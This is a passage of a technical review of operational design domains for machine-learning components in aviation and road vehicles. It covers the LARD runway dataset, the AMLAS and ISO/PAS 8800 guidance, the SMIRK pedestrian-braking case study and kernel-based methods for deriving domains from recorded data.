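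The requirement of full visibility also conflicts with the cone. The cone extends to 0.08 nautical miles, or about 148 metres, from the aiming point, which lies 300 metres beyond the threshold. If these figures are taken literally, an aircraft at the near end of the cone has already passed the threshold, so a forward-facing camera cannot capture the whole runway. Each condition looks reasonable in the system's terms, and the conflict appears only when someone works out what the image would contain. The second version of LARD stops 280 metres before the threshold.

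### What the checks on LARD established

LARD's training set contains 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways. The test set has about 2,200 synthetic images of 79 other runways, plus 103 real images that the team took from landing videos and labelled by hand. Cappi and colleagues compared these sets with one another and with the cone.

To check completeness, they plotted the aircraft's positions and found that the training images span the whole cone, while the smaller test set still covers a variety of positions. The airports are spread around the world, and their surroundings include snow, cities, water and mountains. To check representativeness, they compared the runways' positions, shapes and sizes in the images. Most bounding boxes have a ratio of height to width between 0.5 and 1.5, most runways fill between 20 and 80 per cent of their box, and the distributions for training and test data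 look similar. They considered a box of 25 by 25 pixels large enough for a person to find the runway, and nearly all the boxes are larger than that. Very large boxes are rare, so the detector has few examples from the last moments of the approach.

These checks cannot show that the distribution of images matches that of real landings. Cappi and colleagues assume that the test set faithfully represents the image-level ODD and then measure the training set against it. But the same generator produced nearly all of both sets, so agreement between the two sets shows that the generator is consistent. In the real images, runways are shifted towards the bottom right, probably because the cameras were in cockpits rather than in the nose.

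A plot that spans the cone also does not show how many images are inside it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked all six parameters for 12,212 of the training images. Only 7,868, or about 64 per cent, met every limit, probably because Ducoffe and colleagues generated approaches by adding Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, to the middle of each range. If each of six independent parameters stayed within its range 93 per cent of the time, each would look nearly perfect in a separate histogram, but all six would be within range together only 65 per cent of the time.

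Dario and colleagues removed the other images before training their detector. They could not check the restriction to good weather in the same way, because LARD records the aircraft's position, its attitude and an estimated time of day, but not weather or lighting. The only evidence of those conditions is in the images themselves, which supports the case for image-level parameters.

A related problem is that the labels are accurate only if the runway coordinates used to make them match the imagery. Cappi and colleagues consider their accuracy requirement satisfied because software projects the runway's corners into each picture automatically. But when Bougacha and colleagues extended LARD to five image sources, they found that the coordinates in a public runway database were often a few metres out, and that the same runway could lie in a slightly different place in each source. An error of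 3 metres is about 10 pixels at half a nautical mile with the assumed camera. They had to correct the coordinates separately for each source.

### A second cone, with a blurred edge

Bougacha and colleagues also revised the cone, because sampling from the first version had produced unrealistic landings. The new cone runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold. The permitted roll now depends on distance: up to 30 degrees either way beyond 4,500 metres, 15 degrees between 4,500 and 2,500 metres, and 10 degrees closer in. They describe the cone as tighter, which is true of the lateral path angle and the near end, but the ranges for pitch, yaw and vertical path angle are wider than before.

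When an image shows several runways, the software labels each one separately as inside or outside the ODD, because the aircraft may be in the approach cone of one runway and outside that of its neighbour. Bougacha and colleagues also add an "Extended ODD" for cases in which a parameter exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit. They needed this tolerance because positions differ slightly between image sources, and because rolling or pitching the aircraft changes its yaw relative to the runway.

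They then trained two detectors, one to find only runways inside the ODD and one to find those in the extended band as well. The first still detected 4,632 of the 8,178 extended runways in the test data (about 57 per cent), and the second detected 7,808 (about 95 per cent). The second detector scored lower on the strict ODD (0.63 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect), largely because the scoring counted its correct detections of extended runways as false alarms.

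So the first detector did not learn the boundary well, and it probably could not have, because a runway seen from 2.9 degrees off the centreline looks almost exactly like one seen from 3.1 degrees. Engineers can project the limits of the cone into the image, but this does not create a visible difference at the edge.

### Whether synthetic runways can stand in for real ones

Cappi and colleagues leave their first data requirement, the suitability of the source, for future work. They compare a real photograph of a landing with synthetic versions and note that the surroundings look very similar, but they accept that the use of synthetic images must be justified and checked, and say that nobody has yet written a clear method for this. Ducoffe and colleagues add that Google does not disclose how its tool processes satellite images, so the images could contain biases that nobody outside the company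 can identify.

Bougacha and colleagues later used the same aircraft positions to generate about 110,000 images from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. A detector trained only on images from X-Plane, one of the simulators, did well on X-Plane images and poorly on those from the other four sources. Training on all five gave the best average result. Because all the sources depict the same runways, at least some of them must differ from reality in ways that matter to a detector. The experiment cannot show which, because it compares synthetic images only with other synthetic images.

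In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used real images from an aircraft fitted with cameras, which most researchers lack. They trained detectors on 1,000 real images, on 10,000 synthetic images from X-Plane, or on both, and tested them on 200 real daytime images from eight airports that were in none of the training sets. The average precision, out of 100, was 58.6 with real images, 59.0 with synthetic ones and 65.3 with both. On real night images, the detector trained on real daytime images scored 15.2, while one trained on synthetic images, half of them night scenes, scored 43.2.

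This is good evidence that synthetic images are useful for training, including for conditions that the real data lack. It does not show that a synthetic image is as useful as a real one, because the synthetic images outnumbered the real ones ten to one and all the detectors had already learned from ordinary photographs. Developers who test on synthetic images also need to know whether a detector's score on them predicts its score on real ones. This is the harder part of the suitability requirement, and it remains unanswered because Chigot and colleagues tested only on real images.

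In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed a direct measure of similarity between simulated and real images. They sorted 469 real approach images, from LARD and online videos, and 404 images from their own simulator into coastal, desert, mountain and urban scenes. A general-purpose image model turned each image into a list of numbers, which they reduced to a point on a two-dimensional map. A simulated image passed if it lay closer to real images of its own category than to those of at least two of the other three. In the five runs they report, between 90 and 95 per cent of simulated images passed, but in four of those runs fewer than half of the coastal images from the middle of the approach passed.

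The real and simulated images still formed neighbouring but distinct groups on the map. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that plausible rendering is not enough to transfer an error model from simulation to reality, and that their 90 per cent criterion is not a safety threshold. The measure also covers the whole scene, while a detector depends on the edges and markings of the runway, so a simulated desert airport could pass because its sand looks realistic even if its runway does not.

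## The view that the domain belongs to the vehicle and the model receives requirements

Cappi and colleagues translated a landing cone into pixels to give their runway detector its own ODD. Road engineers usually skip that step. They use an ODD to describe the conditions in which a vehicle drives, and they set requirements for the performance of a learned component inside the vehicle and for the data its developers use.

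One reason is that people outside the company have to read an ODD. A city deciding whether to admit driverless shuttles can find out how often it snows there and whether cyclists use the route, but not whether the contrast of the shuttle's camera images stays above some limit.

The other reason is that a component's errors matter only through their effect on the vehicle. Where radar can take over in fog, it is more useful to ask how often the camera model may miss a pedestrian, given what the radar catches, than to ask whether fog is inside the model's domain. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) hold that safety considerations have meaning only within the wider system and its operating context, and they allow lighter requirements on a learned component where conventional components provide redundancy.

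### How engineers write a road ODD

Engineers start from a taxonomy, a tree of conditions that a vehicle might meet. The taxonomy in the international standard ISO 34503 has three main branches: scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). The standard builds on PAS 1883, an earlier taxonomy from the British Standards Institution. Engineers go through the tree and mark the conditions the vehicle can handle.

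They also need a rule for conditions they do not mention. A permissive ODD includes those conditions, while a restrictive ODD excludes them.

ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, has developed a machine-readable format called OpenODD. ASAM (2022) presented the concept as a way for authorities to determine whether a vehicle may drive in their area. In one of the two notations that the concept paper proposed, an ODD for the factory shuttle might read:

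```
MODE Restrictive
INCLUDE site_taxonomy
SUITABLE site_road EXCEPT WHEN up_slope
SUITABLE daylight
SUITABLE rain EXCEPT WHEN heavy
```

Snow does not appear in these lines, so the first line puts it outside the ODD. Changing "Restrictive" to "Permissive" would let the shuttle drive in snow and at night. ASAM recommends the restrictive mode as the general setting because the vehicle was not designed for unforeseen conditions.

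Words such as "heavy" need definitions too. In one of ASAM's examples, rain is heavy when it falls at more than 5 millimetres per hour in drops over 1 millimetre across. The concept also lets one condition depend on another, which the tables of Werner and colleagues could not do. In ASAM's example, a vehicle may drive at up to 80 kilometres per hour, but at no more than 40 in heavy fog. ASAM's version of this rule in the notation used above is wrong, because its last line, read literally, also forbids slow driving in heavy fog. Version 1.0.0, which ASAM (2025) released that April, defines a common data model that engineers can write out as plain text, as a spreadsheet or in a language for test scenarios.

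A shared format makes it possible to compare ODDs. In ASAM's example, a city expects automated vehicles to cope with dense traffic moving at up to 60 kilometres per hour, with cyclists, and with fog and snow. A manufacturer's vehicle drives at up to 50, handles light and medium traffic, and cannot handle cyclists, fog or snow. The city should therefore keep the vehicle's automated mode switched off. The difference in speed alone is not an obstacle, because a vehicle can drive slower than the traffic around it as long as it copes with that traffic. A program that compared the two numbers without distinguishing traffic speed from vehicle speed would report a conflict that does not exist.

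### Drawing test scenarios from the ODD

An ODD contains conditions but no events. A single-lane road with a T-junction and passenger cars is part of an ODD, and it becomes a scenario once an engineer specifies that one car turns across another's path. Test engineers write some scenarios well inside the ODD and others at its boundary, where they check that the vehicle falls back to a safe state.

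There are always too many combinations to run, so engineers have to choose. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, document such a choice in detail. SMIRK is an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians, and it runs only in a simulator. Its developers divided six parameters into classes: three starting points for the pedestrian, three distances, six pedestrian figures, three walking speeds, five directions and three car speeds. This gives

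3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,430 combinations.

Borg and colleagues reduced these to 25 by pairwise testing, in which a small set of scenarios combines each class of one parameter at least once with each class of every other. The pairwise coverage cannot be complete, although they describe it that way, because six figures and five directions make 30 pairs and each scenario covers only one of them. Their published list contains 21 of the 30. Only one scenario has a pedestrian coming straight towards the car, and there the car hit her at almost full speed.

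### From a safety requirement to a dataset

Scenarios test the whole vehicle, but a detector's developers need requirements for the detector itself. AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, describes how to set them in three steps.

In the first step, safety engineers identify what could go wrong at the vehicle level and how the learned component could contribute. They then allocate the component a safety requirement that does not mention machine learning. In AMLAS's example, when the vehicle is 50 metres from a crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position.

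The second step turns this into requirements that developers can measure on a model. AMLAS always requires two kinds. Performance requirements are numerical, such as locating a feature to within 5 pixels or identifying people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements state the variation across which the model must perform, such as a range of lighting or any pose of the person. The numbers should reflect the harm an error could do. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less serious than misreading it as 70, although both add the same amount to a plain error count.

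The third step derives requirements on the data. Two of them, completeness and accurate labels, also appear in Cappi and colleagues, though AMLAS ties completeness to the conditions in the robustness requirements. The images must also be relevant, meaning they match the intended use, for example in camera height, and balanced, so that no important group is too rare. AMLAS cites a model for detecting kidney failure for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men.

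Domain experts then check, by review or in simulation, that a component meeting the requirements would make the system safe. Information also flows upwards, as in EASA's scheme. Developers who discover a new way for the model to fail report it to the engineers responsible for the system's safety.

AMLAS acknowledges that the second step is difficult. People understand "identify pedestrians" without spelling it out, and AMLAS describes a "semantic gap" between what they intend and any explicit list of requirements. According to AMLAS, a complete list is very hard to write for a system that operates in an open environment.

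### The requirements on SMIRK's detector

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK and published the entire safety case, the structured argument that the component is safe. They kept the vehicle's ODD very small so that they could finish. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres per hour on a single-lane country road with clear markings, on a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 kilometres per hour.

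In SMIRK, a radar scans for objects ahead. When it calculates that a collision is less than four seconds away, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second model, a runtime monitor for out-of-distribution inputs, checks whether the image resembles the training data. SMIRK does not brake for an object that the monitor rejects.

The system-level requirement is to brake if and only if the car is about to hit a pedestrian. The developers derived two hazards from it, missing a pedestrian and braking for nothing. Both can kill, but the driver can compensate only for the first, by braking. The first hazard led to a requirement to identify pedestrians, and the second to a requirement to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data.

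Some of the numbers in the detector's requirements follow from the vehicle's ODD. At 70 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the requirements. But the ODD also includes people running towards the car at almost 15 kilometres per hour. Such a person is four seconds from a collision at about 94 metres, which is beyond that range.

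Other numbers have a weaker basis, including the most prominent one, the required accuracy of 93 per cent. It comes from the example in AMLAS, which concerned pedestrians at crossings. Borg and colleagues checked that it worked for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from an acceptable rate of accidents. The requirement therefore lacks the link to the vehicle's safety that makes this approach appealing.

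The requirements also contain two restrictions that do not appear in the ODD as the paper summarises it. The detector only has to recognise people who are upright, so a person lying on the road is inside the vehicle's ODD but outside what the detector has to handle. Borg and colleagues also describe errors on children more than 80 metres away as "outside the ODD", although the 80-metre limit comes from the detector's requirements. In effect, the detector had its own domain, but nobody had written it down in one place and compared it with the vehicle's.

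### What the tests of SMIRK found

The developers generated all their images in the simulator, using eight human figures and five simple shapes such as cones and pyramids. They trained on three of the figures and kept three others for a final verification by engineers who had not helped build the model. The table below shows the results on the 208,884 verification images. Percentages are of all images in the given range or, in the last row, of all five-image sequences.

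| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced twice the permitted number of false positives. About half were pyramids, and most of the rest were real children whose boxes the detector had drawn badly, so braking would have been right. The out-of-distribution check rejected every pyramid and brought the number of false positives well below the limit.

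Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with the check meets all the requirements, and it does meet the limits they used in testing. But their specification requires that, in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, the component miss a pedestrian at most once, while their results table allows 3 per cent of sequences to fail. With the check, 2.3 per cent fail, which is too many under the specification. The detector alone fails the requirement on false positives.

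Almost all the extra misses were of men. Across all distances, the check raised misses of women from 74 to 87 and misses of men from 54 to 2,600. The only man in the verification data was a construction worker, and the check probably rejected him because of his work clothes, since the two men and one woman in the training data wore casual or business clothes. The developers include road workers among the pedestrians in the ODD, so these images were out of distribution but inside the written domain. Rejecting them satisfied the requirement to reject unfamiliar inputs but violated the requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

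Such a rejection could have serious consequences in use, because SMIRK permanently treats an object as an anomaly once the check has rejected it. One data requirement was to include images of every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The full dataset met this requirement, but the training set did not.

In the simulated drives, SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including the four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes, such as pyramids. These results are reasonable evidence that the parts work together, but weak evidence about false alarms, since the objects on real roads are things like signposts, deer and plastic bags. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that using simulated data especially limits the value of such negative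 examples.

### The input space in ISO/PAS 8800

When SMIRK appeared, road vehicles had no published safety standard specifically for AI. In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which applies to safety-related AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It requires developers to define the AI system's input space (the range of inputs it has to handle) and to refine that definition as they learn more.

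*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a traffic-sign detector and describes the detector's input space in two parts. The semantic part is the environment in which the vehicle must drive safely, written as an ODD in the structure of ISO 34503. The syntactic part covers the format of the data that reaches the detector, such as image size and resolution. The model still has no separate ODD, but its developers must describe its inputs as well as the vehicle's surroundings.

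Hawkins derives the requirements more fully than SMIRK's developers did. The analysis starts from how many stop signs a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. From this, engineers work out the acceptable probability of missing any single sign, then how many camera frames the vehicle's decision software needs before it acts. The detector must therefore find a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames taken within 80 metres of it. Hawkins gives no figures for the earlier steps, so a reader cannot check them.

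The calculation also depends on how misses cluster. If each frame had an independent 5 per cent chance of a miss, the detector would miss five in a row about once in 3.2 million attempts. But successive frames of the same sign look alike, so a detector that misses one may well miss the next. An average over frames does not show this clustering, but SMIRK's requirement on sequences of five images addresses it.

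For robustness, Hawkins lists six conditions across which the detector has to perform: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. Together they have

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

The dataset must contain samples of every viable combination. In the example it has about 52,000 images, or roughly 30 per combination if all were viable and equally common. These also have to cover 43 classes of sign. Heavy rain turned out to be too rare, so the example adds synthetic images.

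This list is close to a model-level ODD as Kaakai and colleagues define it, because it names the parameters, gives their allowed values and applies to one learned component. The dispute with aviation is therefore partly about where to put the list. Putting it in a robustness requirement attaches a required level of performance, which an ODD alone lacks. The advantage of EASA's constituent-level ODD is that engineers can trace it line by line to the system's domain. The same check on SMIRK would have exposed its restriction to upright pedestrians.

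The list also has the problem that led Cappi and colleagues to turn to image properties. Its fog levels include "high", but the verification measures tolerance to artificial haze, and the selected model meets its target up to a haze value of 0.5. Somebody has to decide which level of real fog corresponds to 0.5, and the example does not explain how. If it corresponds to "medium", the detector meets its requirements in only part of its input space, and ISO/PAS 8800 then requires the detector's developers to report this to the engineers responsible for the surrounding system.

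Rail engineers working on driverless trains, for instance in the German project safe.trAIn, also have to choose whether to write a separate domain for the model. Neither the road standards nor EASA's guidance binds them, so road practice does not show which option they choose.

### Missing rules for datasets

Developers who have a list of conditions still have to show which images belong to each one. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a 2026 doctoral paper from the Technical University of Ilmenau, Rabe argues that the main automotive safety standards leave this out. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and ISO 21448 with hazards caused by a function performing too poorly, but according to Rabe, neither explicitly supports managing datasets or specifying an ODD formally.

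This is a fair criticism of those two standards, but Rabe does not discuss ISO/PAS 8800, which fills part of the gap. Its August 2024 draft already had a chapter on data, covering datasets from requirements to maintenance. Hawkins also lists a rule that developers must be able to trace dataset requirements to safety requirements.

Rabe's proposal goes a step further, down to the single image. It treats the ODD as a set of scenarios, each of which combines the vehicle's possible movements, those of other road users and a description of the environment. Logical constraints remove impossible combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway. Each remaining scenario s then receives its support D(s), the set of data points that show it. Developers can use this to check three properties:

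- Completeness: D(s) is not empty for any scenario.
- Sufficiency: D(s) contains at least some minimum number of data points.
- Distribution: the sizes of the sets represent the ODD without bias.

A minimum of 100 images for each combination in Hawkins's list would require 172,800 images of stop signs alone. Developers can also use the link in the other direction and delete any image that supports no scenario. Rabe expects this to shrink datasets considerably without harming performance, but the experiments that would test this on three public driving datasets are still to come. They will also need labels for conditions such as rain, which the LARD dataset, for example, lacks.

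## The view that the domain should be derived from recorded data

Engineers can derive the ODD from records of operation, whereas Rabe's proposal starts with a written ODD and searches the dataset for images that support it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed method for deriving the ODD from records. Christensen also co-wrote the top-down process that Werner and colleagues tried on pyCASX, so both views have supporters in the same DLR institute.

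The argument for starting from data is based on how operating parameters depend on one another. Experts can usually give the range of each parameter, since an aircraft's designers know how high and how fast it flies. But Christensen and colleagues argue that some dependencies are almost impossible to define in advance, especially those involving something as complex as the weather. For example, an aircraft's landing speed depends on the wind and visibility, and nobody can fully describe how wind, visibility, temperature and rain vary together. If an engineer doesn't know about a dependency, the written domain will omit it and include combinations that never occur. Records of real flights reflect the dependencies whether or not anyone has noticed them.

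One objection is that the argument is circular. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires a well-defined and validated ODD from which developers sample their data, and EASA wants much the same. If the data come first, something other than the ODD must have determined what to record. A manufacturer with years of recordings from aircraft in service can partly avoid this problem, because it has recorded whatever those aircraft encountered, but the designers of a new aircraft have no such recordings.

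### Polytopes and convex hulls

A domain with dependencies needs a more flexible shape than a box. One option is a polytope, a region with flat faces that generalises the polygon to any number of dimensions. Engineers can write a convex polytope as a list of linear inequalities, Ax ≤ b, in which x contains the parameters and each row describes one face. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.)

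Nenchev (2025), in *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles*, uses a polytope for a cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. If v is the car's speed in metres per second and h the gap in metres, the ODD requires

h ≥ 5 and h ≥ 0.9v,

along with limits on the speeds of both vehicles. Up to 20 kilometres per hour, the fixed minimum of 5 metres decides the matter. At 130, the gap must be at least 32.5 metres. A box could not express this, but two inequalities can.

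A polytope has flat faces, so it can only approximate a curved boundary such as that of the factory shuttle's stopping rule, v + v²/5 ≤ s. For more complicated domains, Christensen and colleagues describe a union of several convex polytopes. Both approaches require someone to know the inequalities.

The simplest way to get a polytope from data is to take the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the points. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. A convex hull cannot have holes or notches. Suppose a collision-avoidance system's domain excludes cases in which the other aircraft is within 300 feet of the same height and at most 8 seconds from its closest approach. The records may still include one aircraft 400 feet above and another 400 feet below, both 5 seconds from closest approach. If the other parameters are equal, the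 hull also contains the point halfway between these records, where the other aircraft is at the same height and 5 seconds from closest approach, even though the domain excludes that case.

When there are very many parameters, hulls exclude too much instead. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that in datasets with more than 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the existing ones. A hull around a set of camera images would therefore exclude almost every new image, even ordinary ones.

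### How the kernel method works

Christensen and colleagues build the domain up from individual records. Engineers first sort the records into those inside the domain and those known to lie outside it, and set aside some of the inside records for later. A program then merges any remaining inside records that differ by less than the resolution of the instruments, because duplicates would distort the result. In a test on a ring-shaped domain, duplicates reduced the overlap with the duplicate-free region to 0.685, where 1 is perfect, and merging them raised it to 0.936.

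Each remaining record becomes an anchor point with a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a single parameter x and an anchor xᵢ, the kernel is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²),

where σᵢ is its width. With several parameters, the kernel has a separate width for each. The program then combines the kernels of all N anchors into an overall affinity:

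α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)).

The same formula gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. A condition has a high affinity if it is very close to one anchor or fairly close to several, and the affinity never exceeds 1.

The widths come from the spacing of the records. Let D be the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour. If an anchor's own nearest neighbour is at distance d, the squared width is approximately

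σ² = (ln N) × D² × exp(−d/D).

Anchors in crowded areas get wide kernels, which cover the gaps between records, while isolated anchors get narrow ones. This is cautious, since a lone record may be an error, but rare conditions then add little to the domain.

Next, the program deals with the points known to be outside the domain, for which engineers set a maximum affinity. As long as any of these points exceeds the maximum, the program finds the one with the highest affinity and shrinks the kernel that contributes most at that point. Christensen and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends.

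The last step sets the threshold for membership. Engineers choose what share of valid conditions they will accept excluding by mistake, say 10 per cent, and the program calculates the affinity of each record set apart at the start. With 999 such records, it takes the 100th lowest affinity as the threshold. A future record then has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling below the threshold, if it comes from the same conditions as the records set apart. This guarantee does not limit how many invalid conditions the domain includes.

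### A domain from two records

Suppose the shuttle's archive contains only two usable visibility records, at 20 and 24 metres. Then N is 2, and D and d are both 4 metres. The squared width is 0.69 × 16 × 0.37, or about 4 square metres, so each kernel is about 2 metres wide.

Halfway between the anchors, at 22 metres, both kernels have the value exp(−½), or 0.61. The affinity there is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85. At 18 metres, the nearer kernel is again 0.61 but the other is only 0.01, so the affinity is about 0.61. There are no spare records for setting a threshold, so this example uses 0.5. The domain then runs from about 17.6 to 26.4 metres.

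Suppose the engineers know that 18 metres is outside the domain and allow a maximum affinity of 0.1 there. If each step halves the squared width of the nearer kernel, three steps reduce the affinity at 18 metres from 0.61 to 0.37, then 0.14, then 0.03. The lower end of the domain rises to about 19.1 metres. But the kernel shrinks on both sides of its anchor, so the affinity at 22 metres also drops, from 0.85 to 0.61, although the engineers had not ruled out 22 metres. In 72 tests on artificial domains, this side effect removed at most 5 per cent of the valid test points that the domain had previously included.

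### How the method compares with a hull

Christensen and colleagues tested both methods on the notch described above, the excluded region with a height difference of at most 300 feet and at most 8 seconds to go. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points in this region. The kernel method accepted 4.2% when it had only records from inside the domain, and 0.55% after the engineers added points from the region as known outside points. This improvement depends on someone knowing about the region and having records from it. The method is not guaranteed to exclude an unsafe region that is missing from the outside points.

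The kernel method also did better on artificial shapes, with one exception. For a domain made of two separate discs, its overlap with the true domain was 0.855, against 0.488 for the hull, which filled in the space between the discs. For a ring, the hull did slightly better, with 0.898 against 0.892. The ring's hole takes up only a sixteenth of the full disc, so filling it in hardly affects the score, although the error would be serious if the hole were the region where aircraft collide.

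The advantage disappears when the method is compared with other statistical methods. A Gaussian mixture model, a standard way of describing where data lie, was slightly better at separating points inside the domain from points outside it on all five artificial domains tested. Christensen and colleagues wanted a method that gives the same domain whatever order the records arrive in, so that a reviewer can reproduce it, and they do not claim that it estimates density better. Their tests confirm that the order makes no difference beyond rounding errors.

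Their hardest artificial domain had five parameters. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method wrongly accepted 86 per cent of the points outside it, because so many kernels overlapped that nearly every point had an affinity close to 1. Setting the threshold on held-out data largely solved this. In a separate series of tests that included the same domain, thresholds set this way excluded at least 93.6 per cent of outside points.

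### The collision-avoidance test

Christensen and colleagues ran a more realistic test on VCAS and HCAS, the vertical and horizontal parts of the collision-avoidance system. They had a known domain from earlier research for comparison. For VCAS, this domain covers height differences of up to 3,000 feet either way, vertical speeds of up to 3,000 feet per minute, the last 40 seconds before closest approach and nine possible values for the previous advisory. The other aircraft always flies level.

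They derived a domain from the recorded states and checked it on a million test points for each part. They spread half the points evenly over a slightly enlarged version of the known domain and placed the other half close to anchors. Precision is the share of accepted points that belong to the known domain, and recall is the share of points in the known domain that the method accepts.

| | VCAS | HCAS |
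|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Precision at every threshold | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Precision if every point were accepted | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Recall at the loosest threshold | 0.633 | 0.655 |
| Recall with a 10 per cent exclusion budget | 0.592 | 0.461 |

The precision is less impressive than it looks because all the anchors come from inside the known domain. A method that accepted only the anchors would have perfect precision.

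Recall can be below 90 per cent even when the method keeps to its budget of excluding at most 10 per cent of valid conditions. The budget applies to future records like those in the archive, while recall is measured across the whole known domain, large parts of which contain no recorded states. For example, the known domain includes an aircraft descending at 3,000 feet per minute when the system has just told it to climb, although that combination may be rare in practice.

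More records of the same kind would probably not help. With only 5,000 VCAS anchors, recall at the loosest threshold was still about 0.63. Christensen and colleagues prove that the volume on which the derived and true domains disagree shrinks to zero as the number of anchors grows, but their proof assumes the anchors are drawn evenly from the whole domain, and these were not.

It is unclear whether low recall is a fault here. If the missing combinations cannot occur, leaving them out was correct and the known domain is too large. If they are merely rare, the method has excluded conditions in which the system needs to work. The test cannot tell these cases apart because both known domains give only a range for each parameter, with no dependencies. For the same reason, it does not test the main argument for using data, which is that records reveal dependencies that experts miss. The artificial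 domains do contain dependencies, but their designers wrote those down in advance.

The HCAS test also shows what can go wrong without expert knowledge. The kernels treat bearings of 179 and −179 degrees as 358 degrees apart, when they are only 2 degrees apart. Someone with a basic knowledge of bearings could have corrected this.

### When two ODDs count as similar

If one team writes a domain and another derives one from data, they need a way to tell whether the two amount to the same thing. Christensen and colleagues propose a formal definition. They describe an ODD by its parameter space, the region R that satisfies all its conditions, a function f that gives an output for each point, and a set Ω of possible noise values. Two ODDs are similar if and only if

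f₁((R₁ ∖ Z₁) × Ω₁) = f₂((R₂ ∖ Z₂) × Ω₂)

for some sets Z₁ and Z₂ that have no volume, such as single points or boundary lines. In other words, the two ODDs must produce the same set of outputs once such negligible inputs are removed.

Two ODDs can be similar without having the same parameters. In the paper's example, the first ODD has two parameters that are both at least 0 and add up to at most 2, and its output is their sum. The second has one parameter between 0 and 2, which is also its output. Both produce every number from 0 to 2, so they are similar.

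This definition is too permissive for many safety purposes. VCAS has only nine outputs, so any part of its domain in which all nine occur over some volume is "similar" to the whole, even if it leaves out half the altitudes. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the definition does not account for what the parameters mean, how often each output occurs or which outputs are hazardous, and leave refinements to future work. In their own tests, they compare the regions directly.

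### Dense data and safe operation

Christensen and colleagues concede the more basic limit that the derived domain shows where data are dense, which need not be where operation is safe. If pilots often flew too close to thunderstorms, those flights would be in the archive and therefore in the domain. Safe take-offs from Schiphol would be outside the domain if the archive had none. Engineers can mark the thunderstorm flights as outside points, but this relies on a safety judgement that did not come from the records. Christensen and colleagues have also not tested what happens when engineers label records wrongly or when conditions change between development and use.

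They reply that the method supplements expert specification and does not replace it. They present the derived domain as one reproducible piece of evidence within a broader safety case, and as an aid where expert knowledge is scarce. This is reasonable, but it is a smaller claim than deriving the domain from data alone. The method may be most useful for comparing the derived domain with the one experts specify. Where the experts' domain includes conditions with no records, they have to decide whether those conditions are impossible or simply unrecorded. Nenchev, who starts from a written domain, likewise recommends combining formal analysis with real data, because real datasets may miss relevant scenarios. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), the DLR group also works on the related problem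 of covering a domain that experts have written.

The derived domain also lacks the distributions that EASA's definition of an ODD requires. Once repeated records are merged, the shape of the domain no longer reflects how often they occurred, although the program keeps the counts. Engineers could use those counts to supply the distributions, but a distribution copied from an archive cannot reveal a bias in that archive. The blank rows in Werner and colleagues' HCAS table have the same problem.

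### Using records of performance

One response to the problem of density is to record both the conditions and the model's performance in them. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, did this for a publicly available object detector. They ran it on a public set of 10,000 driving images, of which 8,753 had usable labels, and noted for each image whether the detector had made an error. They also recorded eight conditions, including weather, road type, time of day, brightness and contrast. A learning algorithm then grouped the training images into ten clusters and predicted unreliable detection in two of them.

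They used the clusters to write an ODD in the style of ISO 34503. It includes clear, partly cloudy, overcast and snowy weather, on city streets and highways, at any time of day. It excludes certain dark images of city streets on clear nights and certain images of city streets on overcast days. People can read such a list much more easily than 622,110 anchors.

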